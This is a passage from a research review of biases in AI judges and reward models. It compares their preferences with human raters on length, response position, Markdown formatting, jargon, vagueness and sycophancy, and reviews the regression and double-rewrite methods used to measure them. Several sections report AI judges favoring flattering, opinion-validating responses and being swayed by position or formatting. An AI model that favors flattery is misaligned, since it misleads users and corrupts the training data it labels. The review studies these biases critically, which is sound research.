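With larger judges, the result depends on the task. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied answers in several Indian languages. On pairs of answers to health questions, kappa was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between judges and people. In a second dataset, three people and five judges scored each answer separately, and the researchers calculated the average correlation between individual raters:

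| What they scored | Between people | Between judges | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

In the first two rows, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. They apparently responded to something that people cared about less. Most of the gap disappears in the last row, where the task is mostly checking requirements. Similarly, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of 54 judges reached human-like agreement on 1,994 items, but people agreed closely with one another on those items (kappa of 0.80).

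Comparing AI judges with an averaged human score can hide this kind of gap, because an average of three people is less noisy than one person and so easier to agree with. Mukherjee and colleagues show that correlating the judges with the average raises the 0.418 in the last row to 0.519. The judges would then seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other, but the 0.474 for people comes from comparing one person with another. The researchers avoid this mismatch by holding out one person and comparing both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. Many claims that a judge is as good as a human annotator depend on which comparison the researchers used.

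In these experiments, adding more AI judges didn't solve the problem, because their average score moved toward what the judges had in common instead of toward the human scores. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did. It warns against using AI judges as drop-in replacements for human annotators.

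The pairs on which AI judges disagree with each other also tend to differ from the pairs on which people disagree with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev marked the pairs on which two labelers differed most, and found an overlap of less than 7% between the pairs that divided models and those that divided people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that a judge's uncertainty is at best weakly correlated with human disagreement on MT-Bench. This is a problem for developers who want to label easy pairs with AI and send the hard ones to people, because the judge may be confident about the pairs that people find difficult.

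## What regressions show about the strength of each preference

A labeler who often picks the longer response may like length, or may like the examples, lists and extra facts that tend to come with it. A regression on many features at once can sometimes tell these apart. It treats the log-odds that response A wins as a weighted sum of the measured differences between the responses:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = w_1\,\Delta f_1 + w_2\,\Delta f_2 + \dots$$

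In a regression on several features, the weight on length comes from pairs that differ in length but are similar in the other features. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of all pairs, but only 50% of the pairs in which both responses have lists or neither does. The regression will give lists a positive weight and length a weight near zero.

A regression can separate the effects of two features only if they vary independently in enough pairs. If every long response had lists and no short one did, it would be impossible to tell whether labelers preferred length or lists. Statisticians check for this overlap with the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of one feature's variation that the other features predict. A factor of 2 makes the margin of error on a feature's weight about 41% wider than if the features were unrelated.

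A regression also can't adjust for anything the researchers didn't measure, and quality is usually the hardest thing to measure. If a labeler gives quality a weight of $a$ and length a weight of $b$, and each extra unit of length comes with $\rho$ units of unmeasured quality, the estimated weight on length is roughly $b + a\rho$. For example, if $\rho = 0.3$ and people and a judge both have $b = 0.2$, but people have $a = 0.5$ and the judge has $a = 1$, the regression would give length a weight of 0.35 for people and 0.50 for the judge. The judge would look more biased toward length even though it only gives quality more weight. Label noise also scales all the weights, so the pattern across features is more informative than any single weight.

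Movva and colleagues' regression controlled only for length. The four regressions below include more features, and most adjust for at least part of the difference in quality.

### Six features, two sources of votes

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *POLYRATING*, adapted the rating systems behind chatbot leaderboards. An ordinary system gives each model one rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. In the new version, a model's rating also depends on the response it gave. Without the terms for different kinds of task, the rating of model $m$ in comparison $g$ is

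$$R_m(g) = R_m^{\text{base}} + \sum_j \alpha_j\, f_j(g, m)$$

Here $f_j(g,m)$ is the amount of feature $j$ in the model's response, and $\alpha_j$ is the number of rating points that one unit of the feature adds, whichever model wrote the response. The base rating accounts for a model's average quality, so if a strong model writes long answers and a weak one writes short answers, the strong model's wins don't automatically count as a preference for length. Quality can still be confounded with length within one model's responses, since its longer responses may also contain more useful information.

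The team fitted the system to human votes from Chatbot Arena and separately to LLM judges' verdicts from WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. "Average effect" in the table is the coefficient multiplied by the average difference in the feature within a pair. For comparison, 50 points separated the first and tenth models on Arena.

| Feature of the response | People: coefficient | People: average effect | LLM judges: coefficient | LLM judges: average effect |
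|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +131 | +41 | +252 | +48 |
| Second position | +3 | +3 | +38 | +38 |
| Formality | −120 | −15 | −38 | −4 |
| Positive sentiment | +57 | +8 | +4 | 0 |
| Repetitiveness | −22 | −5 | +75 | +9 |
| Readability | +73 | +11 | −33 | −4 |

The coefficient for length was almost twice as large for the judges as for people, but the average effect was only 19% larger because the judges compared responses that differed less in length. Length enters the formula as a base-10 logarithm, so the coefficient is the value of a tenfold increase. For people, dividing the average effect (41) by the coefficient (131) gives an average difference of 0.31, which means that one response was typically about twice as long as the other. The same division for the judges gives 0.19, or about 1.6 times as long. If the judges had compared pairs like those on Arena, the average effect of length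 would have been about 79 points instead of 48.

The coefficient is the better guide to taste, while the average effect describes how much length mattered in these particular votes. Doubling a response's length is worth 39 points with people and 76 with the judges. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, the longer of two otherwise equal responses would win 56% of the time with people and 61% with the judges. (The paper prints the conversion with $e$ in place of 10, which would give 52% and 55%, but its Arena ratings appear to follow the usual scale.)

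Noise alone can't explain the differences in the table, because it would change all the coefficients by the same factor. Length has about twice as much weight with the judges as with the human labelers, formality has a third as much, and repetitiveness and readability have the opposite sign. The repetitiveness coefficient may partly reflect length, though. Repetitiveness is the share of words that have already appeared in the text, which rises as the text gets longer, so its coefficient could include some of the effect of length that the logarithm of length misses.

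A bigger problem is that the human and AI votes are on different prompts and different responses. Hard requests may need longer and denser answers, and people who chat casually on Arena may have good reason to dislike a formal tone. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that judges prefer denser text than people do, but they only compared Arena users with judges on WildBench.

### Position bias

Position preference is the easiest of these to measure. If the order of the responses is random, it is unrelated to quality, length or anything else in the text, so unmeasured quality can't distort the estimate. The judges' 38 points mean that the second of two equal responses would win about 55% of the time, compared with 50.4% for people's 3 points.

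Newer LLM judges still show position bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time on a dataset of 27,734 pairs. All three LLM judges chose it significantly more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more than 60% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports large differences between judges of machine-written summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs when the order changed. On 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second, and on only one did it pick whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on only 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for one position.

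The direction of position bias isn't universal. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports a preference for the first response on every criterion and in every language. For overall quality, judges consistently chose the first position in 16% of pairs and the second in 5%. When judges ranked five responses at once in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the response in each position was ranked first between 18% and 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

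With random ordering, position bias acts as label noise. If a judge ignores the text in a fifth of pairs and picks the second response, a response that would otherwise win 80% of the time wins 74%. A fixed order is more harmful. If a developer always listed one model's response second, the labels would favor that model's style. Labeling each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, largely removes the problem but doubles the number of judgments needed.

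### People and 32 models on the same Arena pairs

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, compared the preferences of people and 32 language models on the same pairs of responses. They used about 5,200 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena in which the user had picked the better of two responses. These covered ten kinds of request, plus a separate group of unsafe ones. They compared the responses on 29 properties, such as friendliness, clarity, support for the user's opinions and freedom from severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses on nearly all of these properties, and software counted the words. A pair counted as different in length only if the shorter response had fewer than 70% as many words as the longer one.

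Because the regression includes response errors as a variable, it adjusts for some of the differences in quality that other studies leave out. The table shows how often a response would win if it were better in one respect and equal in all others, averaged over the types of request.

| Advantage | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
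| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

On the log-odds scale, GPT-4-Turbo gave severe errors more than twice the weight that people did. Some of this difference is probably due to noise, since the fitted regressions predicted 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's choices and only 78% of people's. But noise can't change the order of people's preferences, which also differed from GPT-4-Turbo's. Length was among people's three strongest preferences in four of the ten kinds of request: advice, conversation, factual questions and code. It was never among GPT-4-Turbo's top three. For advice, people's strongest preferences were for rich information, length and good formatting, while GPT-4-Turbo's were for avoiding severe errors, being clear and giving rich information.

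Some human preferences were worse than GPT-4-Turbo's, at least for a developer who wants truthful answers. When users expressed an opinion, they most strongly preferred responses that supported it, while GPT-4-Turbo most strongly preferred responses without severe errors. When the prompt contained a mistake or a biased assumption, GPT-4-Turbo most strongly preferred responses that corrected it, while people gave corrections little weight. People also disliked responses that admitted the model's limits, especially in conversation and after unsafe requests. A reward model that perfectly matched these users' preferences would favor responses that flatter users and hide uncertainty.

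The gap on errors may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo both judged the responses and identified their errors. If it wrongly marked a statement as false, it would probably also be less likely to prefer that response, while people's votes wouldn't be affected. Four of the researchers checked 50 samples and agreed with 160 of the 188 errors listed, so mislabeled errors could explain some of the gap. No other model got above 65.3% for severe errors, which is close to people's 62.9%. Those models hadn't identified the errors themselves, but most were weaker than GPT-4-Turbo and may have missed some, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is real.

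Li and colleagues also compared ten base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that developers had fine-tuned as assistants. Except for the smallest Llama 2 model, the weights of the base and fine-tuned versions had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. Fine-tuning did make the models more decisive. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts rose from 0.68 to 4.06. In the terms used earlier, fine-tuning mostly reduced $s$ rather than changing the balance of tastes. A fine-tuned judge could therefore look much more biased than its base model without acquiring any new taste.

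The team then tested whether the weights could predict judges' preferences on new responses. They told GPT-4-Turbo to write responses with the three properties that had the highest weights for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 82%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, aiming for the properties with the highest weights for that judge raised the win rate by less than one percentage point, while aiming for those with the lowest weights reduced it to 22%. These results suggest that the regressions found more than coincidental correlations, but they don't isolate the effect of any one property because the instructions changed several at once.

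### Scientists and judges on cited answers

The most recent of the four regressions uses judgments from experts instead of casual users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 pairs from SciArena, where 102 researchers compared answers to scientific questions. Four open-weight judges labeled the same pairs in both orders. Three were general-purpose models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic-70B, was specially trained to compare responses.

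The regression is a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect for each feature while allowing for differences between the models that wrote the answers, the question types and the scientific subjects. As in the rating system above, this removes much of the difference in average quality between models. The features have variance inflation factors below 2, so they overlap little enough for the regression to estimate their effects separately. The table shows by how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature rises by one standard deviation.

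| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 (n.s.) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| Content missing from the other response | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 (n.s.) | −0.4 (n.s.) | −12.8 |

In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant. The researchers showed no reliable preference for length, while the three general-purpose judges showed a strong one. The second row measures the credit a longer response gets for adding new material, so the first row is closer to measuring a preference for length itself.

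This time noise probably isn't the explanation. On unique content and citation diversity, the three judges' average effects are both about 3.5 times as large as people's. If people had the judges' tastes and were noisier by that factor, their length effect would be about +3 points. The 95% confidence interval for people runs from −3.4 to +1.0. (The human effects used to work out the factor are themselves imprecise, so this is a rough check.)

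Skywork's result is encouraging because it shows that a judge of similar size can have almost no preference for length. Hou and colleagues suggest that its special training may be the reason. But Skywork penalized extra citations far more than people did.

Asking the four judges not to let length influence their evaluation hardly helped. They gave the same verdict as before 97% to 99% of the time. Even if every changed verdict had moved toward the shorter response, the share of wins for longer responses would have fallen by at most 3 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed 5% to 16% of verdicts, but the paper doesn't report whether their preference for length changed.

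On ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset of 169 pairs judged by people with or working toward PhDs, people instead favored longer responses more than the AI judges did. One standard deviation of extra length raised a response's chance of winning by 21.4 points with people, but by only 9.1 with Llama, 11.2 with Gemma and 5.9 with Qwen. Skywork again showed no significant preference for length. The human estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 14 to 29 points, but even the lower end is above all the judges' estimates.

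Unmeasured differences in quality may be part of the reason. Every ResearchQA pair compares a response from GPT-4.1 mini with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression doesn't control for which model wrote each response. If one model usually wrote the longer answer and the experts preferred it for other reasons, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of those other reasons. The paper instead suggests likely differences in the annotators, the procedure and the responses, and leaves the question open.

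In ResearchQA, people also noticed mismatches between citations and reference lists that the judges seem not to have detected. Some responses cited sources missing from the reference list, or listed sources they never cited in the text. Each standard deviation increase in these mismatches lowered a response's chance of being preferred by people by 10 points, but had no significant effect on any judge's preferences. People could open the cited sources, while the judges saw only the text.

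### A model of the gap itself

The regressions so far estimate people's preferences and the judge's preferences separately. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the difference directly with the model mentioned earlier, which they call Bridge. If $z_{\text{people}}$ is people's hidden score for a response or pair, the judge's score is

$$z_{\text{AI}} = c\,z_{\text{people}} + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

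where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are features such as length. If $c = 1$, a feature that both like equally has a $\gamma$ of zero, and a positive $\gamma$ means that the judge gives the feature more credit than people do.

Nobody can observe the human score, so the researchers fit the formula using people's verdicts instead. They first obtain the probability that the judge gives to each possible verdict, either directly from the model or by sampling its answer 50 times, and convert these probabilities into the judge's score, $z_{\text{AI}}$. Rearranging the formula gives $z_{\text{people}} = (z_{\text{AI}} - \gamma_1 x_1 - \gamma_2 x_2 - \dots)/c$, so regressing people's verdicts on the judge's score and the features yields $c$ and every $\gamma$.

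They applied this to 5,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and about 2,800 rated responses from the BigGen Bench benchmark. They began with 47 features and merged those that were closely correlated. On Arena, three differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The table shows them for four of the judges, in points on the judge's score per standard deviation of the feature.

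| Feature | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −0.90 | −1.02 | −2.05 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −1.27 |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.74 |

By this measure, judges favor bold text more than people do and length less. The three open-weight judges showed the same pattern, and the coefficient on length was also negative for every judge on BigGen Bench. The prompt can't fully explain the result, because although the open-weight judges' Arena prompt called for concise answers, the GPT judges' prompt didn't mention length. None of the differences was significant on technical questions, though the smaller sample made them harder to detect.

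The result on length contradicts the SciArena figures and conflicts with the common practice of correcting judges' scores for an assumed preference for long answers. It also contradicts a direct comparison in *PRIMEAPE*, which reports that GPT-4o mini, one of the same judges, favored longer responses 11.3 points more than people did.

One possible cause is that the formula assumes a judge differs from people only through the listed features. Real judges also make other mistakes, so their scores are a noisy measure of what people like. If people favor length, length then helps predict the human choices that the judge got wrong, and the judge appears to undervalue length in the regression.

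The effect can be large. Suppose one standard deviation of length adds 0.5 to people's score, and the rest of their score has a variance of 1. Suppose also that a judge gives length the same credit but makes unrelated errors with a variance of 1. The method would estimate a $\gamma$ of −0.5 for length, although the true value is zero. If the errors had a variance of 4, the estimate would be −2.0.

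Those two figures are close to the real ones for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model that presumably makes more mistakes. Another sign of the same problem is that the three differences in the table grow almost in proportion from one judge to the next, as they would if the judges differed mainly in how much error they make. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the similarity between judges to biases they share because of similar training, which is also possible. They warn that omitted features can distort the estimates, but their simulations of a misspecified model don't include independent errors by the judge. Until someone tests the effect of such errors, the negative length figures are weak evidence that judges like length less than people do.

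Bridge can also correct a judge's verdicts using a few dozen to a few hundred human labels. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the judge's probabilities, and adding the features helped only a little more. The feature differences may matter more for what a reward model learns than for predicting individual votes.

### Where the four regressions agree

The regressions agree most about substance. GPT-4-Turbo gave severe errors more weight than people did, and all four SciArena judges responded at least twice as strongly as researchers to content that the other response lacked. Some of this difference arises because the AI judges' choices are less noisy, and extra content isn't always correct, but neither result suggests that AI judges look at style instead of substance.

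There is also some agreement across the regressions that people care more than AI judges about a lively or pleasant tone. Arena users rewarded positive sentiment, while the WildBench judges barely did. In Bridge, creativity and engagement mattered more to people than to the judges. The evidence on sentiment is less clear, because Bridge's several measures of it on BigGen Bench give conflicting results.

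Length has a moderate effect. For most general-purpose judges, a typical difference in length changes the win rate by 5 to 11 points, compared with 26 points for severe errors with GPT-4-Turbo. In a simple count, the judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* chose the longer response 53.7% of the time. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which uses questions about software, length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between AI and human scores. But even a moderate preference can affect many labels, because almost every pair differs in length, while many pairs contain no severe error.

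The regressions give mixed results on whether judges favor length more than people do. Judges favored it more on SciArena and in the comparison of WildBench with Arena, while people favored it more on ResearchQA, in Bridge and in the ranking of preferences on Arena. In most other recent comparisons, judges favored length more. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), and in 248 of them it chose a longer answer over the concise one that people preferred. In *PRIMEAPE*, the average judge favored length 4.7 points more than people did, though two small models favored it about 2 points less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 69% of the time, ranging from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish.

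Much of the disagreement seems to come from the human labels. Across SciArena and ResearchQA, the length effect for Llama, Gemma and Qwen stayed between 6 and 11 points, while the effect for people ranged from −1 to +21. A judge whose own length preference barely changes could therefore overstate people's preference for length in one dataset and understate it in another.

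## What happens when only one feature of a response is changed

In a dataset like ResearchQA, the longer response may also be better in ways nobody measured. Researchers can avoid this problem by having a language model rewrite a response so that only one feature changes, then showing both versions to people and to AI judges. In the snake plant example, they might turn the list of five tips into a paragraph containing the same tips. Both versions are equally accurate, so a difference in accuracy can't explain a preference for the list. If people choose the list 55% of the time and a judge chooses it 80% of the time, the judge's bias relative to people is 25 percentage points.

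All of this depends on the rewrite changing nothing else, and language models are not very good at changing nothing else.

### Why researchers rewrite twice

A model that turns a list into prose will often fix typos and smooth out clumsy sentences along the way. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effect of the list with the effect of the tidying. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a simple remedy, which is to rewrite the rewrite. Start with a prose response $y$. The rewriter turns it into a list, $y'$, and then turns that list back into prose, $y''$. The estimated effect of the list on a reward model's score $r$ is the average of

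$$r(y') - r(y'')$$

The original drops out of the comparison. Both remaining versions come from the rewriter, so both should have its tidy grammar.

Reber and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. The reward model FsfairX gave one such review a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate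 stayed close to it.

The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. Typos probably meet the first assumption, but length may not, because models tend to add information when they lengthen a response and remove it when they shorten one, so those side effects don't cancel.

For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewriting than in a plain comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias in reward models may come from how people measured it.

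### Five features, people and seven models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare people with models on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (validating the user's opinion and echoing the user's wording) and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions all expressed an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions concerned language-processing research. GPT-4o wrote all the responses and rewrites.

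Three people voted on each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The models were four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

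Skew, measured separately for the model and for people, is how often they pick the version with more of the feature. The model's bias relative to people is its skew minus theirs. Miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the human majority, for whatever reason.

The table gives the results for the reward models. The last column is calculated from the paper's agreement rates and leaves out pairs without a clear majority.

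| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Pairs where all three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 16% |
| List structure | About 90% | 89.5% | 42% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Similar, slightly lower | 22% |
| Vagueness | Far below the models' | About 61% | 57% |

Reward models agreed with people most often on structure, where they disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of pairs. This is partly because both groups nearly always chose the list. Two labelers who each pick the list 90% of the time would disagree on only 18% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated.

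The reward models chose responses with jargon about half the time, but people disliked jargon, so the models were biased toward it by 27 points relative to people. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, slightly more than the 49% expected if their choices were unrelated to people's.

The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, but they also strongly preferred sycophantic responses, choosing them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This is one of the clearest examples of a surface preference that AI judges don't share with people, at least on these questions.

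The human percentages are less reliable than they look. Three people voting at random would all agree on 25% of pairs, or a little less with ties, but the three annotators all agreed on only 16% of pairs for length and 22% for sycophancy. So the 50% for sycophancy could mean that people are indifferent to flattery, that some like it and others dislike it, or that the paid annotators, who spent three or four minutes on each task, weren't reading very closely. The sampling error for people's skew is also about 10 points either way. That is too small to explain the gap on sycophancy, but a 10-point gap on another feature would be weak evidence of a real difference.

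The questions used to test vagueness needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers did the voting themselves. They agreed with one another more than the paid annotators did, but they knew what the study was about and could probably tell which version was meant to be vague.

### Did training amplify the preferences?

Bharadwaj and colleagues also argue that ordinary training turns slight imbalances in the data into exaggerated preferences. They examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one response was a list, the label favored it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the label favored it 54.4% of the time. They then calculated how strongly the difference in each feature correlated with choices in the edited pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

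The two correlations show that reward models and people respond differently to these edits. But the correlations have opposite signs, and amplifying a mild dislike in training can't turn it into a liking. The case for amplification therefore has to rest on the training labels, which the paper wrongly describes as human. Based on Liu and colleagues' list, ArmoRM and GPT-4 supplied about 83% of them.

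The gap between the reward models and the people who voted on the edited pairs may instead have come from the training labels, which those people had almost nothing to do with. Perhaps ArmoRM and GPT-4 penalize jargon less than people do, and the reward models learned to do the same. The 54.4% for jargon fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Much of the Skywork data is about math, where technical terms are often appropriate, and people might have favored them there too.

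Skew can also make inherited bias look like amplified bias, whether humans or an AI supplied the labels. A reward model is counted as choosing the response it scores higher, however small the difference. If labelers pick the list 65.5% of the time at equal quality, a perfectly fitted reward model scores lists 0.64 points higher, so it chooses the list in every pair where nothing else differs. Its skew would be 100% without any amplification, and the actual figure was 89.5%. By the same reasoning, labels that favor jargon 54.4% of the time should produce a skew of 100% for jargon, but the actual figure was 47.5%. Neither prediction should hold exactly, because real edits always change a few other things and the training pairs weren't equal in quality, but amplification isn't needed to explain these numbers.

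This doesn't rule out amplification, because a reward model that detects jargon more easily than quality could rely too much on jargon, as the theory predicts. The language model that developers start from also affects bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models that shared a training pipeline but had different underlying language models. On questions that each could answer correctly without a hint, they favored a user's wrong suggestion 24%, 31% and 43% of the time.

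The sycophancy results also don't fit the simplest account of inheritance, in which reward models learn the preferences of AI judges in general. The LLM judges strongly preferred flattery and the reward models didn't. This may be because most of the labels came from a reward model, ArmoRM, whose preferences may differ from the judges'. An obvious and inexpensive test would be to have ArmoRM and GPT-4 label the 500 edited pairs. If ArmoRM accepted jargon about as often as the reward models did, inheritance would be the likelier explanation.

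Some of these preferences were easy to change. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. When they trained on three features together, skew fell from 60% to 45% for length, from 48% to about 23% for jargon and from 61% to 39% for vagueness, while performance on the RewardBench benchmark fell by about 0.9%. When they trained on each feature separately, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, where the reward models hadn't previously favored the feature more than people did, so there was no excess preference to correct.

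### Markdown and prose

*Judging the Judges*, which tested its judges between April and June 2025, measures the effect of formatting more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of its answer to each of 50 questions, with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Five judges compared the versions in both orders. Two people, one of them the paper's author, compared 30 of the pairs.

In the table, the formatting score is the share of verdicts that favored Markdown minus the share that favored prose, over all 50 questions. The length score is calculated the same way for a separate set of pairs, in which the longer version had nearly three times as many words but was supposed to add no facts.

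| Labeler | Chose Markdown (30 pairs) | Formatting score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 53% | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +0.76 | +0.40 |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown more often than the two people did. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so Llama's lead is doubtful, but the leads of Claude and the Gemini models are too large to dismiss as sampling error. Claude strongly favored Markdown but was slightly biased against padding, so "style bias" shouldn't be treated as one thing.

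The preference for Markdown depended heavily on the subject. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown every time on math questions, but on creative writing Claude's formatting score was 0.00 and Gemini's was +0.25. A sensible reader might choose in roughly the same way, because steps and headings help with a calculation and can spoil a story. When *Judging the Judges* asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, the formatting score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

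The 57% for people here is hard to reconcile with the roughly 90% in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. Majority voting explains some of the gap, because if each person picks the list 80% of the time, a majority of three will pick it about 90% of the time. The edits also differed, and the 57% comes from only two people, who agreed with each other on just 53% of the pairs. The conclusion depends on which human figure is used. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a serious formatting bias relative to people if the figure is 57%, but only a modest one if it is 80% or 90%. At those higher figures, GPT-4o favors formatting less than people do.

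(The prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably just a slip in the appendix, because if they had really used it, both versions would have kept their structure and people would hardly have preferred one of them so strongly.)

### When the worse response has the feature

Pairs of equal quality show whether a judge prefers a feature, but not how much quality the judge would give up for it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, using pairs that people had already labeled. For each feature, they removed it from the better response, added it to the worse one, and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The test covered 11 LLM judges and seven reward models.

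| Model | Verdicts overturned by formatting | Verdicts overturned by sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B, v0.2 | 46.8% | 13.6% |
| Skywork reward model, Llama 8B, V2 | 20.4% | 13.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the three judges that so often chose flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' equal pairs, yet here flattery overturned only 8% of its correct verdicts. These results can both hold if a judge uses flattery to break ties but doesn't let it outweigh a real difference in quality. In that case, flattery would mostly damage the close pairs in a preference dataset. The older Skywork reward model, which both teams tested, was easily swayed by formatting and much less by flattery, which matches its group's results on the equal pairs.

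Some overturned verdicts are noise, because edits also turned wrong verdicts into right ones. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 kinds of bias, including response order and claims about majority opinion. Across all 12, Claude's accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

These figures may overstate how well strong judges perform. To make sure that the better response was still better after the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose that response. This check removed between 21% and 42% of the pairs for features like formatting, flattery and length. Some of those rewrites must have been bad, but in other cases the feature being tested may have misled Gemini. The benchmark would then fail to detect a weakness that other strong judges share with Gemini.

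The benchmark also covers authority bias, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes as judges being swayed by authoritative references. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the wrong answer to a question about decimals cites an impressive-sounding book. They list length, position and attractive formatting, but not authority, as the most persistent problems. Nobody voted on the edited pairs, so the test can't show whether people would be more or less impressed by the book than the judges were.

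*Justice or Prejudice?* also counts overlooked fallacies as a bias, but Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has missed an error rather than shown a preference. This distinction is useful for preference data because the two problems need different remedies. A more capable judge should miss fewer errors, but it may favor bold headings just as much. In practice the two problems are hard to separate, because a judge that can't detect the error has little besides style to judge by.

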